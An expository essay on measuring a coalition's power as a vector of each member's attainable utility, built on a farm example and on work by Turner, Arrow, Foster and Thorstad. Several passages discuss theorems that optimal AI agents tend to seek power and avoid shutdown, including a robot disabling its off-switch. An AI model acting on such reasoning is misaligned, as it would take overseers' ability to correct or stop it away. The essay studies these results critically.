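# Measuring a Coalition's Power by What Each Member Could Attain

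## What does it mean for a coalition with fixed goals to have power?

Power is the ability to achieve goals. If one person has one goal, we can measure their power fairly simply by how well their best available option achieves it. A coalition is a finite group of members, each with a fixed goal, who share control of one set of options. Examples include three siblings who inherit a farm and the partners in a firm. Some theorists also describe a single mind this way, as parts that want different things but share one body. A coalition's power is harder to measure because what is best for one member is often bad for another, so the coalition has no single best result.

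One way around this is to average the best result each member could get, which gives one number for the whole group. Another is to list these results, one per member, and compare lists entry by entry. The choice often makes no difference, but it matters when a coalition grows richer on terms that hurt one of its members, because the average may then rise while that member's entry falls.

### Power to do things, and for whom

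"Power" also commonly means getting one's way against other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gives the first big disagreement about the word as whether it means power over someone or power to do something. The sociologist Max Weber took the first view and defined power as the probability that a person can carry out their will despite resistance. Thomas Hobbes took the second and thought of power as a person's present means to "some future apparent Good". Measures of what a coalition's members could attain use Hobbes's sense of the word. They also fit the political theorist Steven Lukes's view that power is a potential that may never become actual. For example, if the siblings' farm could become a forest, the sibling who loves forests gets a high entry, even if the other two would never allow it.

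The measure is limited because each entry describes what the coalition could do for a member, which may be very different from what the member could make the coalition do. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to treating power as something people hold in larger or smaller amounts, because this hides relations of domination. A list of numbers does hide them, since it leaves out who outvotes whom. Using the list also means assuming that the members can act together at all, an ability Hannah Arendt considered central to power.

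The list does capture how well each goal could be achieved from the group's situation. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from the same idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, their work on artificial agents. Money gives people power because it helps with many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because restraint hinders most of them. Their measure, POWER, averages over a distribution of goals that an agent might have.

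Other recent work also measures power by possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want AI systems to protect human power without guessing people's goals, which change and are hard to identify. On their measure, someone who can pick any one of *k* goals and be sure of attaining it has log₂ *k* bits of power, so eight such goals give three bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of the same formula, which adds up a person's capabilities "without asking which goal the human holds".

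To measure the power of a coalition with fixed goals, we first have to know what its members want. Suppose the siblings get a permit to open a quarry on the farm. If the list of possible goals includes having a quarry there, the permit increases their power. But if all they want is fruit, grass and trees, the permit is no use to them unless they can trade it for something they do want.

Real coalitions rarely have fixed goals. In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo describes people, companies and countries as coalitions whose goals bargain with one another and change as a result. His examples include his own younger selves, whose wishes he still tries to respect, and the United States, which began as a coalition of states. Treating goals as fixed is a simplification that gives the question "did this purchase help the members?" a definite answer, because the members want the same things before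 and after the purchase.

In coalition logic, which *Beyond Ability* (2026) describes, a coalition is any subset of a set of agents, and its power is the collection of outcome sets that it can enforce. This definition doesn't involve goals. Attainable utility adds them by scoring what a group can bring about separately for each member, according to that member's goals.

### From one goal to a list

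The siblings' four-hectare farm can illustrate the definitions. One sibling wants as much orchard as possible, another wants pasture, and the third wants woodland.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the member prefers. The woodland sibling's utility is the number of hectares of woodland. When chance affects the outcome, the relevant number is the expected utility, so a coin flip between four hectares and none counts as two.

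A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every situation, such as "plant oaks each autumn, and replant after a fire". A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes results count for less the later they arrive. With a yearly factor of 0.9, a result worth 10 two years from now counts as 8.1. The *optimal value* for a goal is the highest expected, discounted result that any available policy achieves. If the best orchard policy is worth 4 and the runner-up 3, the optimal value for the orchard goal is 4.

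A coalition's *option set* after a given choice is everything it could still bring about, taking into account the choice's costs and delays. If the siblings sell a hectare, their option set loses every plan with four hectares of trees and gains the plans that spend the money. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this precise with decision trees. Each strategy for a tree produces a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over final outcomes, and the option set is the set of all these lotteries. An agent that maximises expected utility values a branch at the value of the best lottery it contains. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption about rationality, though one that fits any ranking of outcomes. A coalition needs this assumption only for grading, since each member has a utility function but the group need not have one.

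A member's *attainable utility* is the best expected result for that member's goal if the coalition used the whole option set for that goal alone. In symbols, for member *i* and option set *S*:

AUᵢ(*S*) = max Vᵢ(π), over every policy π that *S* allows,

where Vᵢ(π) is the expected, discounted result of policy π on member *i*'s utility function. The woodland sibling's attainable utility is 4, because the siblings could give the whole farm to trees.

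Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the term in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They wanted to stop robots from doing irreversible damage when their designers had specified the wrong goal. They took a finite set of extra goals, treated the optimal value for each as a coordinate of a point, and penalized the robot for moving that point. These goals were stand-ins, generated at random in the experiments, whereas in a coalition each coordinate is the optimal value for an actual member's goal.

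The *attainable-utility vector* is the list of these numbers, one coordinate per member. For the farm it is (4, 4, 4), although its four hectares can't be all orchard, all pasture and all woodland at once.

The *Pareto ordering* compares two vectors without averaging. In the version that suits a coalition, found in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013), one vector ranks at least as high as another exactly when none of its coordinates is lower. So (5, 4, 4) ranks at least as high as (4, 4, 4). Many authors also use a strict relation. In *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025), a vector "Pareto dominates" another if it meets this condition and at least one of its coordinates is higher. Neither relation ranks (5, 4, 4) against (4, 5, 4). Any two single numbers can be ranked, as *A Practical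 Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out, so a function that turns each vector into one number makes all vectors comparable, but somebody has to choose that function.

An unranked pair differs from a tie, because a small bonus to either of two tied options would make it the preferred one. Raising (5, 4, 4) to (5.1, 4, 4) still leaves it unranked against (4, 5, 4). An argument recounted in *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that such gaps in a coalition's ranking need not let others exploit it. A market of traders who each maximise a utility function can be impossible to exploit even though the market itself has no preference between some of its possible states, and so maximises no utility function.

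Groups other than farms can also be judged member by member. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) formally models agents that merge their beliefs into one shared probability distribution. It tests whether each agent's expected welfare is at least as high under the shared distribution as under its own. For any number of agents from two up, there are cases where all of them strictly gain. This test measures what each agent expects from the merger, whereas attainable utility measures what each member could get if the group devoted everything to serving that member.

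### Accepting compared with declining

An *acquisition* is a choice that gains resources or abilities. We judge an acquisition by computing one vector for the option set after accepting it and another for the option set after declining it, then comparing the two coordinate by coordinate. Turner and colleagues also treat power-seeking as relative, describing an action as seeking more power than another action, never as simply "seeking power."

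The coalition after the purchase should be compared with the coalition had it declined, not with the coalition today, because some changes would happen either way. Suppose the river will wash away one hectare of the farm next spring whatever the siblings do, and a neighbour offers them a hectare that is good only for fruit trees. Accepting leads to (4, 3, 3) and declining leads to (3, 3, 3). Measured against today's (4, 4, 4), the purchase seems to take a hectare from each of two siblings. Measured against declining, it gives the orchard sibling one more hectare and leaves the other two unaffected. The *Conservative Agency* paper rejects the starting state as a baseline for much the same reason, since an agent would be blamed for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

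Turner and colleagues penalise a robot for both increases and decreases in attainable utility, because a robot that avoids its own shutdown becomes more able to pursue nearly any goal. A coalition's test must instead keep gains and losses separate, because it is meant to show whether attainable utility rose or fell.

"Declining" an offer also has to mean losing it if we want to measure what the offer is worth. If a coalition can decline today and accept tomorrow, its options after declining include accepting tomorrow, so accepting today will look almost worthless. The same paper gives an example in which a robot will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only goal on the list is to stay switched on. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Doing nothing for one step is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the robot can still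 disable the switch on the next step. With the experiments' default discount factor of 0.996, these values are 250 and 249. They differ by only 1, although staying on is worth 250 more than being off.

The options a coalition has after accepting an offer should reflect the costs of accepting, including the price, the wait and any conditions the seller attaches. If a coalition accepts land on condition that it fells its own trees, it gains land but can carry out fewer plans for woodland, so its new option set doesn't contain everything in the old one.

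### Four offers

Now suppose the river causes no trouble and four neighbours each offer the siblings some land. The siblings can accept at most one offer, and they can't go back to one they have declined. None of the new land suits forest trees. Each sibling's utility is the number of hectares their preferred use could cover once everything has grown, without discounting, and a hectare counts the same for each of them. The numbers are invented. If the siblings decline every offer, the vector stays at (4, 4, 4).

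| Offer | New land and conditions | Orchard | Pasture | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 2 ha for fruit, 1 of them also good for grazing; no conditions | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 8 ha for fruit, 1 of them also good for grazing; at most 1 ha of woodland on the whole farm | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 5 ha for fruit or grazing; at most 2 ha of woodland on the whole farm | 9 | 9 | 2 |
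| D | 26 ha for fruit or grazing; no woodland anywhere | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Offer A lowers nobody's coordinate. Offers B, C and D all lower the woodland sibling's, from 4 to 1, 2 and 0.

Whether the siblings become more powerful by accepting B, C or D depends on the measure, and the answers to three questions determine how much. When does an acquisition raise every member's attainable utility? When does it raise the average but lower some member's attainable utility? And what changes if the average is geometric, meaning the *n*th root of the product of the *n* members' attainable utilities?

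## How does averaging over possible goals measure power?

Economists averaged over possible goals long before anyone applied the method to artificial agents. They used it to value a set of options for someone who doesn't yet know what they will want from it. For example, someone booking a restaurant a month ahead may prefer the one with the longer menu, even though they will eat only one dish, because they don't yet know whether they will want fish or lamb.

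### Menus for people with uncertain tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose between menus, or "opportunity sets", from which they will later pick one item. A person has a preference for flexibility if they consider every menu at least as good as any smaller menu inside it. For someone who is sure of their tastes, two menus combined are worth only as much as the better of the two, because their favourite item is already on that one. Kreps did not require this, so a menu with both fish and lamb can be better than a menu with only one of them. Kreps proved that people with such preferences choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes and valued each menu by the expected utility of its best item.

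An observer can't fully recover those tastes and probabilities from the choices, because a menu's value depends only on the product of each taste's probability and its utilities. A larger utility scale can therefore offset a smaller probability. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini later enriched the set of things people choose among and got uniqueness results that Kreps's setup couldn't give.

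In 1995 the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed using this kind of value to measure freedom. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets out the formula. Each taste *j* that a person might turn out to have comes with a utility function uⱼ and a probability pⱼ. The freedom that a set of options *A* offers is

U(*A*) = p₁ max u₁(*a*) + … + pₘ max uₘ(*a*),

where each maximum runs over the options *a* in *A*. The person chooses a set, then learns which taste they have, and then picks the best option for that taste.

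Foster's example is a film fan, Kamala, who wants dancing on some evenings and fighting on others. A dance film is worth 5 to her on a dance evening and −5 on a fight evening. A fight film is worth −3 and 3 respectively, and a third film with some of each is worth 0 on either evening. If the two moods are equally likely, each film alone has an average value of 0. A choice between the dance film and the fight film is worth 4, because she gets 5 on dance evenings and 3 on fight evenings. Adding the mixed film leaves the value at 4, since she would never pick it. Without the fight film, though, the mixed film is useful, and a choice between it and the dance film is worth 2.5.

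An extra option therefore raises the score only if it is the best choice for some taste. Counting options is a special case. Foster notes that Arrow's measure ranks sets purely by size if every ranking of the options is equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options it matches or beats.

Arrow wanted a single number because he thought a concept of freedom had to rank every pair of sets to have any operational meaning. In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), he still gave this "flexibility" interpretation mild support. Foster points out that a complete ranking requires people to agree first on the probabilities and the utility scales.

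### From visits to POWER

Turner and colleagues also take the best option for each goal and then average over goals. Their agent acts over time, so each option is a whole course of action.

A Markov decision process models the agent's situation. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. Each possible goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. The agent collects that number at each time step it spends in the state.

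Suppose an agent could start either in a dead end, where it stays forever, or at a junction, where it can stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. With a discount factor, γ, of 0.9, the weights on all steps from the present one onwards add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10.

The calculation begins with the *visit distribution* of each policy, which lists how many discounted steps the agent can expect to spend in each state. At the dead end the only possible list has 10 visits to the dead end. An agent that leaves the junction at once makes 1 visit to the junction and 9 to its neighbour. In symbols, the visit distribution of policy π from state *s* is

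f(π, *s*) = Σₜ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)],

where e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time *t* and a 0 for every other state. The set of all these lists describes the agent's options without mentioning any goal.

The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of each state's visits times its reward. If the junction gives a reward of 0.3 per step and its neighbour gives 0.8, staying is worth 3 and moving is worth 0.3 + 7.2 = 7.5, so the optimal value for this goal is 7.5. An agent could also walk back and forth between the two states, but this is never the single best policy, whatever the rewards are. Turner and colleagues call such a policy dominated and can ignore it in their theorems.

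The *average optimal value* of a state is its optimal value averaged over reward functions drawn at random from some distribution. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The dead end gives an average reward of 1/2 per step, so its average optimal value is 10 × 1/2 = 5. At the junction, the average reward for the present step is also 1/2, but for the other 9 discounted steps the agent gets the higher of two rewards. The chance that both are below *x* is *x*², so the higher one has density 2*x*, and its mean is the integral of 2*x*² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. The junction's average optimal value is therefore 1/2 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5.

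The order of the steps matters, as it does for Kamala. The agent learns its goal and then chooses a policy. If it had to choose first, every policy would be worth 5 on average, and the junction would have no advantage.

Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't control. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, the dead end's value rises from 5 to 50 if γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, although the agent still can't do anything. Turner and colleagues correct both faults by subtracting the reward of the starting state and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ:

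POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here V\* is the optimal value for reward function R, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. The multiplier divides the sum of future rewards by the total discounted weight of the steps after the present one, γ/(1 − γ), which gives an average reward per future step. In the example, that total is 9, so the dead end's POWER is (5 − 0.5)/9 = 1/2 and the junction's is (6.5 − 0.5)/9 = 2/3. Both results are the same for every γ between 0 and 1.

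An agent that can reach the neighbouring state but can't remain there can get the better of the two rewards only on every other step, so it has less POWER than an agent at the junction. Turner and colleagues calculate its POWER as (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

With uniform rewards, an agent that can go straight to any of *n* states and stay there has a POWER of *n*/(*n* + 1). This is 3/4 for three states and 9/10 for nine, and each additional state adds less than the one before.

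A patient agent's POWER hardly changes when it makes a choice it can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one certain step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is 0.01 for a γ of 0.99. This is another reason to treat an offer the siblings decline as lost.

Counting the states an agent can reach is another way to measure power, but it requires choosing how many steps to look ahead. An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, does roughly this in a simple deterministic world, where it equals the logarithm of the number of sensor states reachable within a set number of steps. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even, so it never converges as that number grows.

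POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues note that there is some policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say you have the power to win. They therefore define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, there are five possible final states, and an agent can reach two of them only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. One that knows how to reach three of the states has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6. Learning can therefore increase power even if the environment stays the same. The woodland sibling's entry of 4 likewise assumes that the siblings know how to grow trees.

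### The siblings' average

POWER works with any distribution whose rewards are bounded, including one that contains only a few goals. To apply it to the siblings, we give each sibling's reward function a probability of 1/3. The average over the distribution then becomes an ordinary average over the members:

POWER = (AU₁ + … + AUₙ)/*n*,

where each AUᵢ is member *i*'s attainable utility with the two corrections applied. Everyone knows what the siblings want, so 1/3 is a weight here and has nothing to do with chance.

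The farm's numbers fit this formula if a sibling's yearly reward is the number of hectares under their preferred use and γ approaches 1, so that the wait for trees to grow becomes negligible. The last column below shows the result when woodland has a weight of 80% and the other two uses have 10% each.

| Offer | Orchard, pasture, woodland | Equal weights | 80% on woodland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
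| A | (6, 5, 4) | 5 | 4.3 |
| B | (12, 5, 1) | 6 | 2.5 |
| C | (9, 9, 2) | 6.67 | 3.4 |
| D | (30, 30, 0) | 20 | 6 |

With equal weights, every offer makes the coalition more powerful. Offer D makes it five times as powerful as declining does.

With 80% of the weight on woodland, offers B and C reduce the coalition's power. D still increases it, and would until woodland's weight passed about 87%. The 80% weight ranks the offers the same way as equal weights would if each hectare of woodland were counted eight times. The same problem arose with Kreps's tastes, where changing a utility scale could have the same effect as changing a probability. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights, and Foster shows that these are exactly the ones in which no taste does worse.

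Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. So they need another way to explain why a junction generally gives an agent more power than a dead end.

### Why more options usually win

Their explanation is to shuffle the rewards among the states and count how often each state comes out ahead.

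Suppose a family can have one of two parcels of land. One is protected woodland, which must always stay woodland. The other is an orchard, which the family can keep or turn into pasture the following year. If a family member's reward is 3 for woodland, 2 for orchard and 1 for pasture, that person does best with the woodland parcel. It gives them 3 per step in the long run, while the orchard parcel gives them at most 2.

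A *relabelling* assigns the same three numbers to the states in a different order. There are six possible orders. The woodland parcel wins in the two that give woodland the 3. The orchard parcel wins in the other four, because its owners can use the land for whichever of orchard and pasture has the higher number.

We can show without listing the orders that the orchard parcel wins in at least as many of them as the woodland parcel. Suppose we take any order in which the woodland parcel wins and swap the rewards for woodland and orchard. The owners of the orchard can now keep it as it is and get woodland's old reward, while woodland brings only orchard's old reward, which was smaller. So the orchard parcel wins after the swap. Different orders remain different after the swap, so each win for the woodland parcel has its own matching win for the orchard parcel.

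Turner and colleagues prove this in general. If state A's options *contain a copy* of state B's, then A has more POWER than B for "most" distributions of goals. A's options contain a copy of B's if swapping some pairs of states turns every course of action available from B into one available from A. In the example, swapping woodland and orchard turns "stay in woodland forever" into "stay in the orchard forever", which the orchard's owners can do.

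"Most" is defined here by relabelling. Applying the same relabelling to every reward function in a bounded distribution gives another distribution, and all the distributions produced this way form what Turner and colleagues call the *orbit*. A state has more POWER for most distributions if, in every orbit, it is strictly ahead at least as often as it is strictly behind. Ties are possible. For example, someone who values woodland, orchard and pasture equally gives both parcels the same score under every relabelling. But if the larger set also includes an option that is uniquely best for some goal, as pasture is here, the state with fewer options can't also have more POWER for most distributions.

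A related theorem covers which actions are optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment that the agent can't reach any other way, and one part contains a copy of the other. Then entering the larger part is optimal at least as often as entering the smaller one, in the same sense of "most".

When γ equals 1, only an agent's long-run behaviour matters, so we need to compare only the patterns the agent could settle into. This makes the theorems apply to many more environments. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck in a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

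An action that leads to a state with more POWER isn't necessarily optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform rewards in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a second action leads to a state with 2/3. The second action is still optimal for two-thirds of goals, because the first is a detour to any outcome that both can reach. POWER is a mean, so it depends on how much can be gained under each goal, while the chance that an action is optimal depends only on which action is better for each goal.

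The theorems also compare only two states at a time. If most distributions rank state A above state B, and most rank B above state C, these may not be the same distributions, so we can't conclude that most distributions rank all three in that order.

### What the theorems leave open

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that results like these don't support the fear that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, partly because of what "most" means. An agent acts on the goals it has, or on its own beliefs about them. What it would do with shuffled rewards doesn't affect its behaviour. The count is informative about real agents only if their designers or surroundings could easily have given them the shuffled rewards, and Thorstad says this needs an argument.

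To show the problem, Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the true moral values among these acts would favor something other than helping her, but that is no reason to expect a halfway decent person not to help.

Thorstad's other main example replaces the state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 99 states and rewards are uniformly distributed, its POWER is 99/100, compared with 1/2 for a single shutdown state. With enough states, Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most relabellings favour entering it. Defenders of the theorems could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same,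 but they would then be judging states by what they are like and could no longer rely on counting them. If they instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, Thorstad says, then teaching agents about Dreamland would be an easy way to get them out of trouble.

The second option is less damaging to the theorems than Thorstad suggests. Adding Dreamland changes what most relabellings favour, but an agent that only wants something outside Dreamland will still stay out. The easy fix might therefore fail with the agents people worry about. But this reply depends on the difference between most goals and an agent's actual goal, so it supports Thorstad's first criticism.

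Turner and colleagues had already conceded some of this. They note that their count gives all relabellings equal weight although some goals may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They also state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theorems beyond perfect optimisers to any "retargetable" way of making decisions, meaning roughly one that would steer towards different outcomes if someone changed its settings. This answers the complaint that real agents are rarely optimal, and useful methods of training AI systems are often retargetable. It also makes the idea of shuffled goals more concrete, because people choose the settings of a training process. Turner also shows that as the power at stake increases, a larger proportion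 of settings lead to power-seeking. But Thorstad's criticism still holds on one point, because people don't choose settings at random, so this proportion isn't the probability that a real system will seek power.

A coalition with fixed goals avoids the Dreamland problem, because its average covers only the goals its members have. If no member wants to count sheep, ninety-nine new ways to count sheep don't increase its measured power, since the best result each member could attain stays the same.

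An option that is better for most possible goals can still be worse for a coalition's actual goals. Suppose three siblings are choosing between the protected woodland parcel and the orchard parcel, and each gets a reward of 1 for woodland and 0 for anything else. The woodland parcel gives them (1, 1, 1) and the orchard parcel gives them (0, 0, 0). Their shared goal has three relabellings, in which all of them want woodland, all want orchard, or all want pasture. The orchard parcel is better under two of the three, as the theorem requires, but these siblings should still take the woodland.

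The theorem does settle how the averages compare for our original siblings, who each want a different land use. Relabeling the three uses still leaves one sibling for each, so the distribution of goals doesn't change and its orbit has only one member. The orchard parcel's average must therefore be at least as high as the woodland parcel's, and it is 2/3 compared with 1/3.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that every sibling does at least as well. With the siblings in the order orchard, pasture, woodland, the woodland parcel gives (0, 0, 1) and the orchard parcel gives (1, 1, 0). Choosing the orchard parcel therefore doubles the average but leaves the woodland sibling with nothing. This can happen because the orchard parcel's options include only a relabelled copy of woodland. If they included woodland itself, as in the cases of inclusion that Tarsney studies, no entry could fall.

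## What does the vector record that the average loses?

The vector shows who gains and who loses. The orchard parcel doubled the siblings' average, but only the vector shows that it left the woodland sibling worse off. In 1993 Foster proposed ranking option sets by comparing such vectors without averaging them. Foster restated the proposal in 2010 and calls what it measures *effective freedom*.

### Comparing sets one preference at a time

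Foster starts with a list of preferences that a person might turn out to have. One option set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, under every preference on the list, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option. The option that meets this test can differ from one preference to another, although a stricter ordering by the economist Amartya Sen requires a single option that meets it under all of them.

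We can represent each set of options by a vector that lists the utility of its best option under each possible preference. One set meets Foster's condition relative to another if none of its coordinates is lower. If we replace the possible preferences with the members' goals, this condition gives the Pareto ordering of attainable-utility vectors.

Kamala's films show how this differs from averaging. The table gives her utility on a dance evening and then on a fight evening, for each film alone and each pair she might choose between. In the average, the two moods are equally likely.

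| Films on offer | Vector | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Dance film | (5, −5) | 0 |
| Mixed film | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Fight film | (−3, 3) | 0 |
| Dance or mixed | (5, 0) | 2.5 |
| Mixed or fight | (0, 3) | 1.5 |
| Dance or fight | (5, 3) | 4 |

Arrow's average gives the three single films the same value. Foster's ordering leaves them unranked because the viewer ranks them in opposite orders in her two moods, so in any pair one film is better for dancing and the other for fighting. The ordering does rank some sets of films. For example, in both moods she would rather have the choice between dance and fight than have only the mixed film.

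The average also loses the information we need to work out how two option sets combine. Someone who can choose from either set gets the higher of the two entries in each coordinate, so (5, −5) and (0, 0) combine into (5, 0). Each film has an average of 0, but the three pairs have averages of 2.5, 1.5 and 4. Foster explains that the average treats the films as equal although they suit very different moods, and a pair's value depends on how those differences match up.

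A coalition has the same problem when it can put off a decision. Suppose a neighbour lets the siblings wait a year, free of charge, before they accept or decline offer B. They can then choose between (4, 4, 4) and (12, 5, 1), so their vector is (12, 5, 4) and their average is 7. If offer B had led to (6, 6, 6), which has the same average as (12, 5, 1), waiting would have given them an average of only 6.

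### When every weighted average agrees

An average needs weights, and different weights can give different answers. Putting 80% of the weight on woodland turned offers B and C from gains into losses, but no choice of weights could turn offer A into a loss.

This follows from a theorem in Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, about indices that combine several scores into one. Suppose *x* and *y* are vectors with one coordinate per member. Then every coordinate of *x* is at least as high as the matching coordinate of *y* exactly when the weighted average of *x* is at least as high as that of *y* for every list of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

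The proof has two short parts. If we subtract the weighted average of *y* from that of *x*, we get

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ).

If no coordinate of *x* is lower than the matching coordinate of *y*, every term is a product of two nonnegative numbers, so the sum can't be negative. Conversely, suppose every weighted average is at least as high for *x* as for *y*. One of these averages puts all the weight on the first member, so it equals that member's coordinate. Therefore x₁ is at least as high as y₁, and the same argument works for every other member.

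Compared with declining, offer A changes the weighted sum by 2w₁ + w₂, which is never negative. Offer B changes it by 8w₁ + w₂ − 3w₃, which is −3 if the woodland sibling has all the weight.

The theorem holds even if we reject giving one sibling all the weight as unreasonable and require every member to have some, because a weight close enough to 1 has the same effect. If the woodland sibling has 90% of the weight and the others have 5% each, offer B lowers the average by 2.25.

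Comparing vectors also doesn't require a common unit. If the woodland sibling counts in tenths of a hectare while the other two count in hectares, offer B lowers the equal-weight average from 16 to 9 instead of raising it from 4 to 6. The vector comparison stays the same, with two entries up and one down. Foster and colleagues point out that it stays the same even if we replace each coordinate with any increasing function of it, such as its square root.

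The paper also describes comparisons that fall between a single average and the full Pareto ordering. We start with the weights we think are best, then allow ourselves to move a share ε of the total weight to anyone. This gives the original average when ε is 0 and the Pareto ordering when ε is 1, since any weights are then allowed. The largest ε for which a comparison still holds measures how robust it is.

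This is easy to calculate for an acquisition. Suppose it raises the average by *g*, and the member who loses most loses *l*. The worst reweighting gives the whole movable share, ε, to that member, which changes the average by (1 − ε)*g* − ε*l*. This change is at least zero as long as ε is no more than *g*/(*g* + *l*). Starting from equal weights, that limit is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4 for offer B, about 0.57 for offer C and 0.8 for offer D. For offer A, the change is at least zero for every ε.

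Offer D therefore has the most robust gain of the three, even though it leaves the farm with no woodland. We can use this measure to judge how far to trust the average when we are unsure of the weights, but a large enough gain for two siblings can still make up for any loss to the third.

### How much goes unranked

Because it uses no weights, the Pareto ordering leaves many pairs unranked. Declining and the four offers give five vectors, and the ordering ranks only one of their ten pairs, placing offer A above declining. The siblings can't use it to choose between B and C, or between A and D.

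How often this happens depends on the data. The United Nations' Human Development Index used to be a plain average of a country's scores for health, education and income. In an earlier version of *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) compared the 2004 scores of 177 countries. Of the 15,576 pairs, 10,875 (just under 70%) kept the same order under all possible weights. Among the ten countries with the highest index, only 4 of the 45 pairs did.

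Two of their examples show what the index leaves out. Australia led Sweden by about 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia scored higher than Sweden on all three measures, so no weights could reverse their order. But Ireland led Canada on only two measures, and moving a tenth of the total weight from education and income to health was enough to put Canada ahead.

The 70% figure is probably too high for a coalition. Countries with high incomes tend to have good health and education too, and Foster and colleagues find that the number of unranked pairs depends on how closely the scores are correlated. If three coordinates were independent random numbers, each vector in a pair would have a 1/8 chance of being higher in all three, so a quarter of pairs would be ranked. With ten coordinates, 1 pair in 512 would be. The share could be even lower for members who compete for the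 same land, because what helps one often hurts another.

Arrow's demand for a measure that ranks every pair seems too strong. The siblings don't need to agree on how much each of them counts before acting on the fact that offer A is better than declining. But Arrow is right that they can't use the Pareto ordering alone to choose between B and C. For that they need something else, such as weights or a vote.

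Foster describes a way to rank every pair of sets, including those the Pareto ordering leaves unranked, without choosing probabilities or utility scales. A set's score is the number of options in the world that it covers. It covers an option if, for each preference, it contains something at least as good. The dance film alone covers only itself, so it scores 1. The dance and fight films together cover all three films and score 3. This ranking never contradicts the Pareto ordering.

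But the count depends on how we list the options. Suppose the studio releases the mixed film in ten versions that Kamala likes equally. Each version now covers all ten and scores 10, while the dance film still scores 1, even though neither film's value to her has changed. Thorstad's Dreamland raised a similar problem for counting goals.

### How the list of goals sets the coverage

The choice of goals also affects how many pairs of sets the Pareto ordering can rank. With one goal, each vector has one coordinate, so we can rank any two sets by comparing two numbers. If the list of goals includes every possible ranking of the options, one set ranks at least as high as another only if it contains everything in the other. If the second set has an option that the first lacks, some ranking on the list puts that option above all others, and the first set does worse under that ranking.

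Most lists are between these extremes. Foster adapts an example from Sen with three good options ("great", "terrific" and "wonderful") and three bad ones ("bad", "awful" and "dismal"). Everyone agrees that each good option is better than each bad one, but people may rank the options within each group in any order. A set with at least one good option then beats any set with none. If both sets have good options, the bad ones don't matter, and one set ranks at least as high as the other only if it includes all of the other's good options. So limited agreement can settle many comparisons that inclusion would leave open.

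Adding a member to a coalition adds a coordinate, so a vector has to meet one more condition to rank above another. This can leave a ranked pair unranked, but it can never rank a pair that was unranked. It can also break a tie. In both of her moods, Kamala does equally well with all three films or with only the dance and fight films, because she never picks the mixed one. If she sometimes wanted a little of both, the mixed film could be her favourite on those evenings, and the larger set would be better.

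### When the goals are unknown

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking predicts what agents with unknown goals would usually choose, so we can't fall back on one when we don't know which goals belong on the list.

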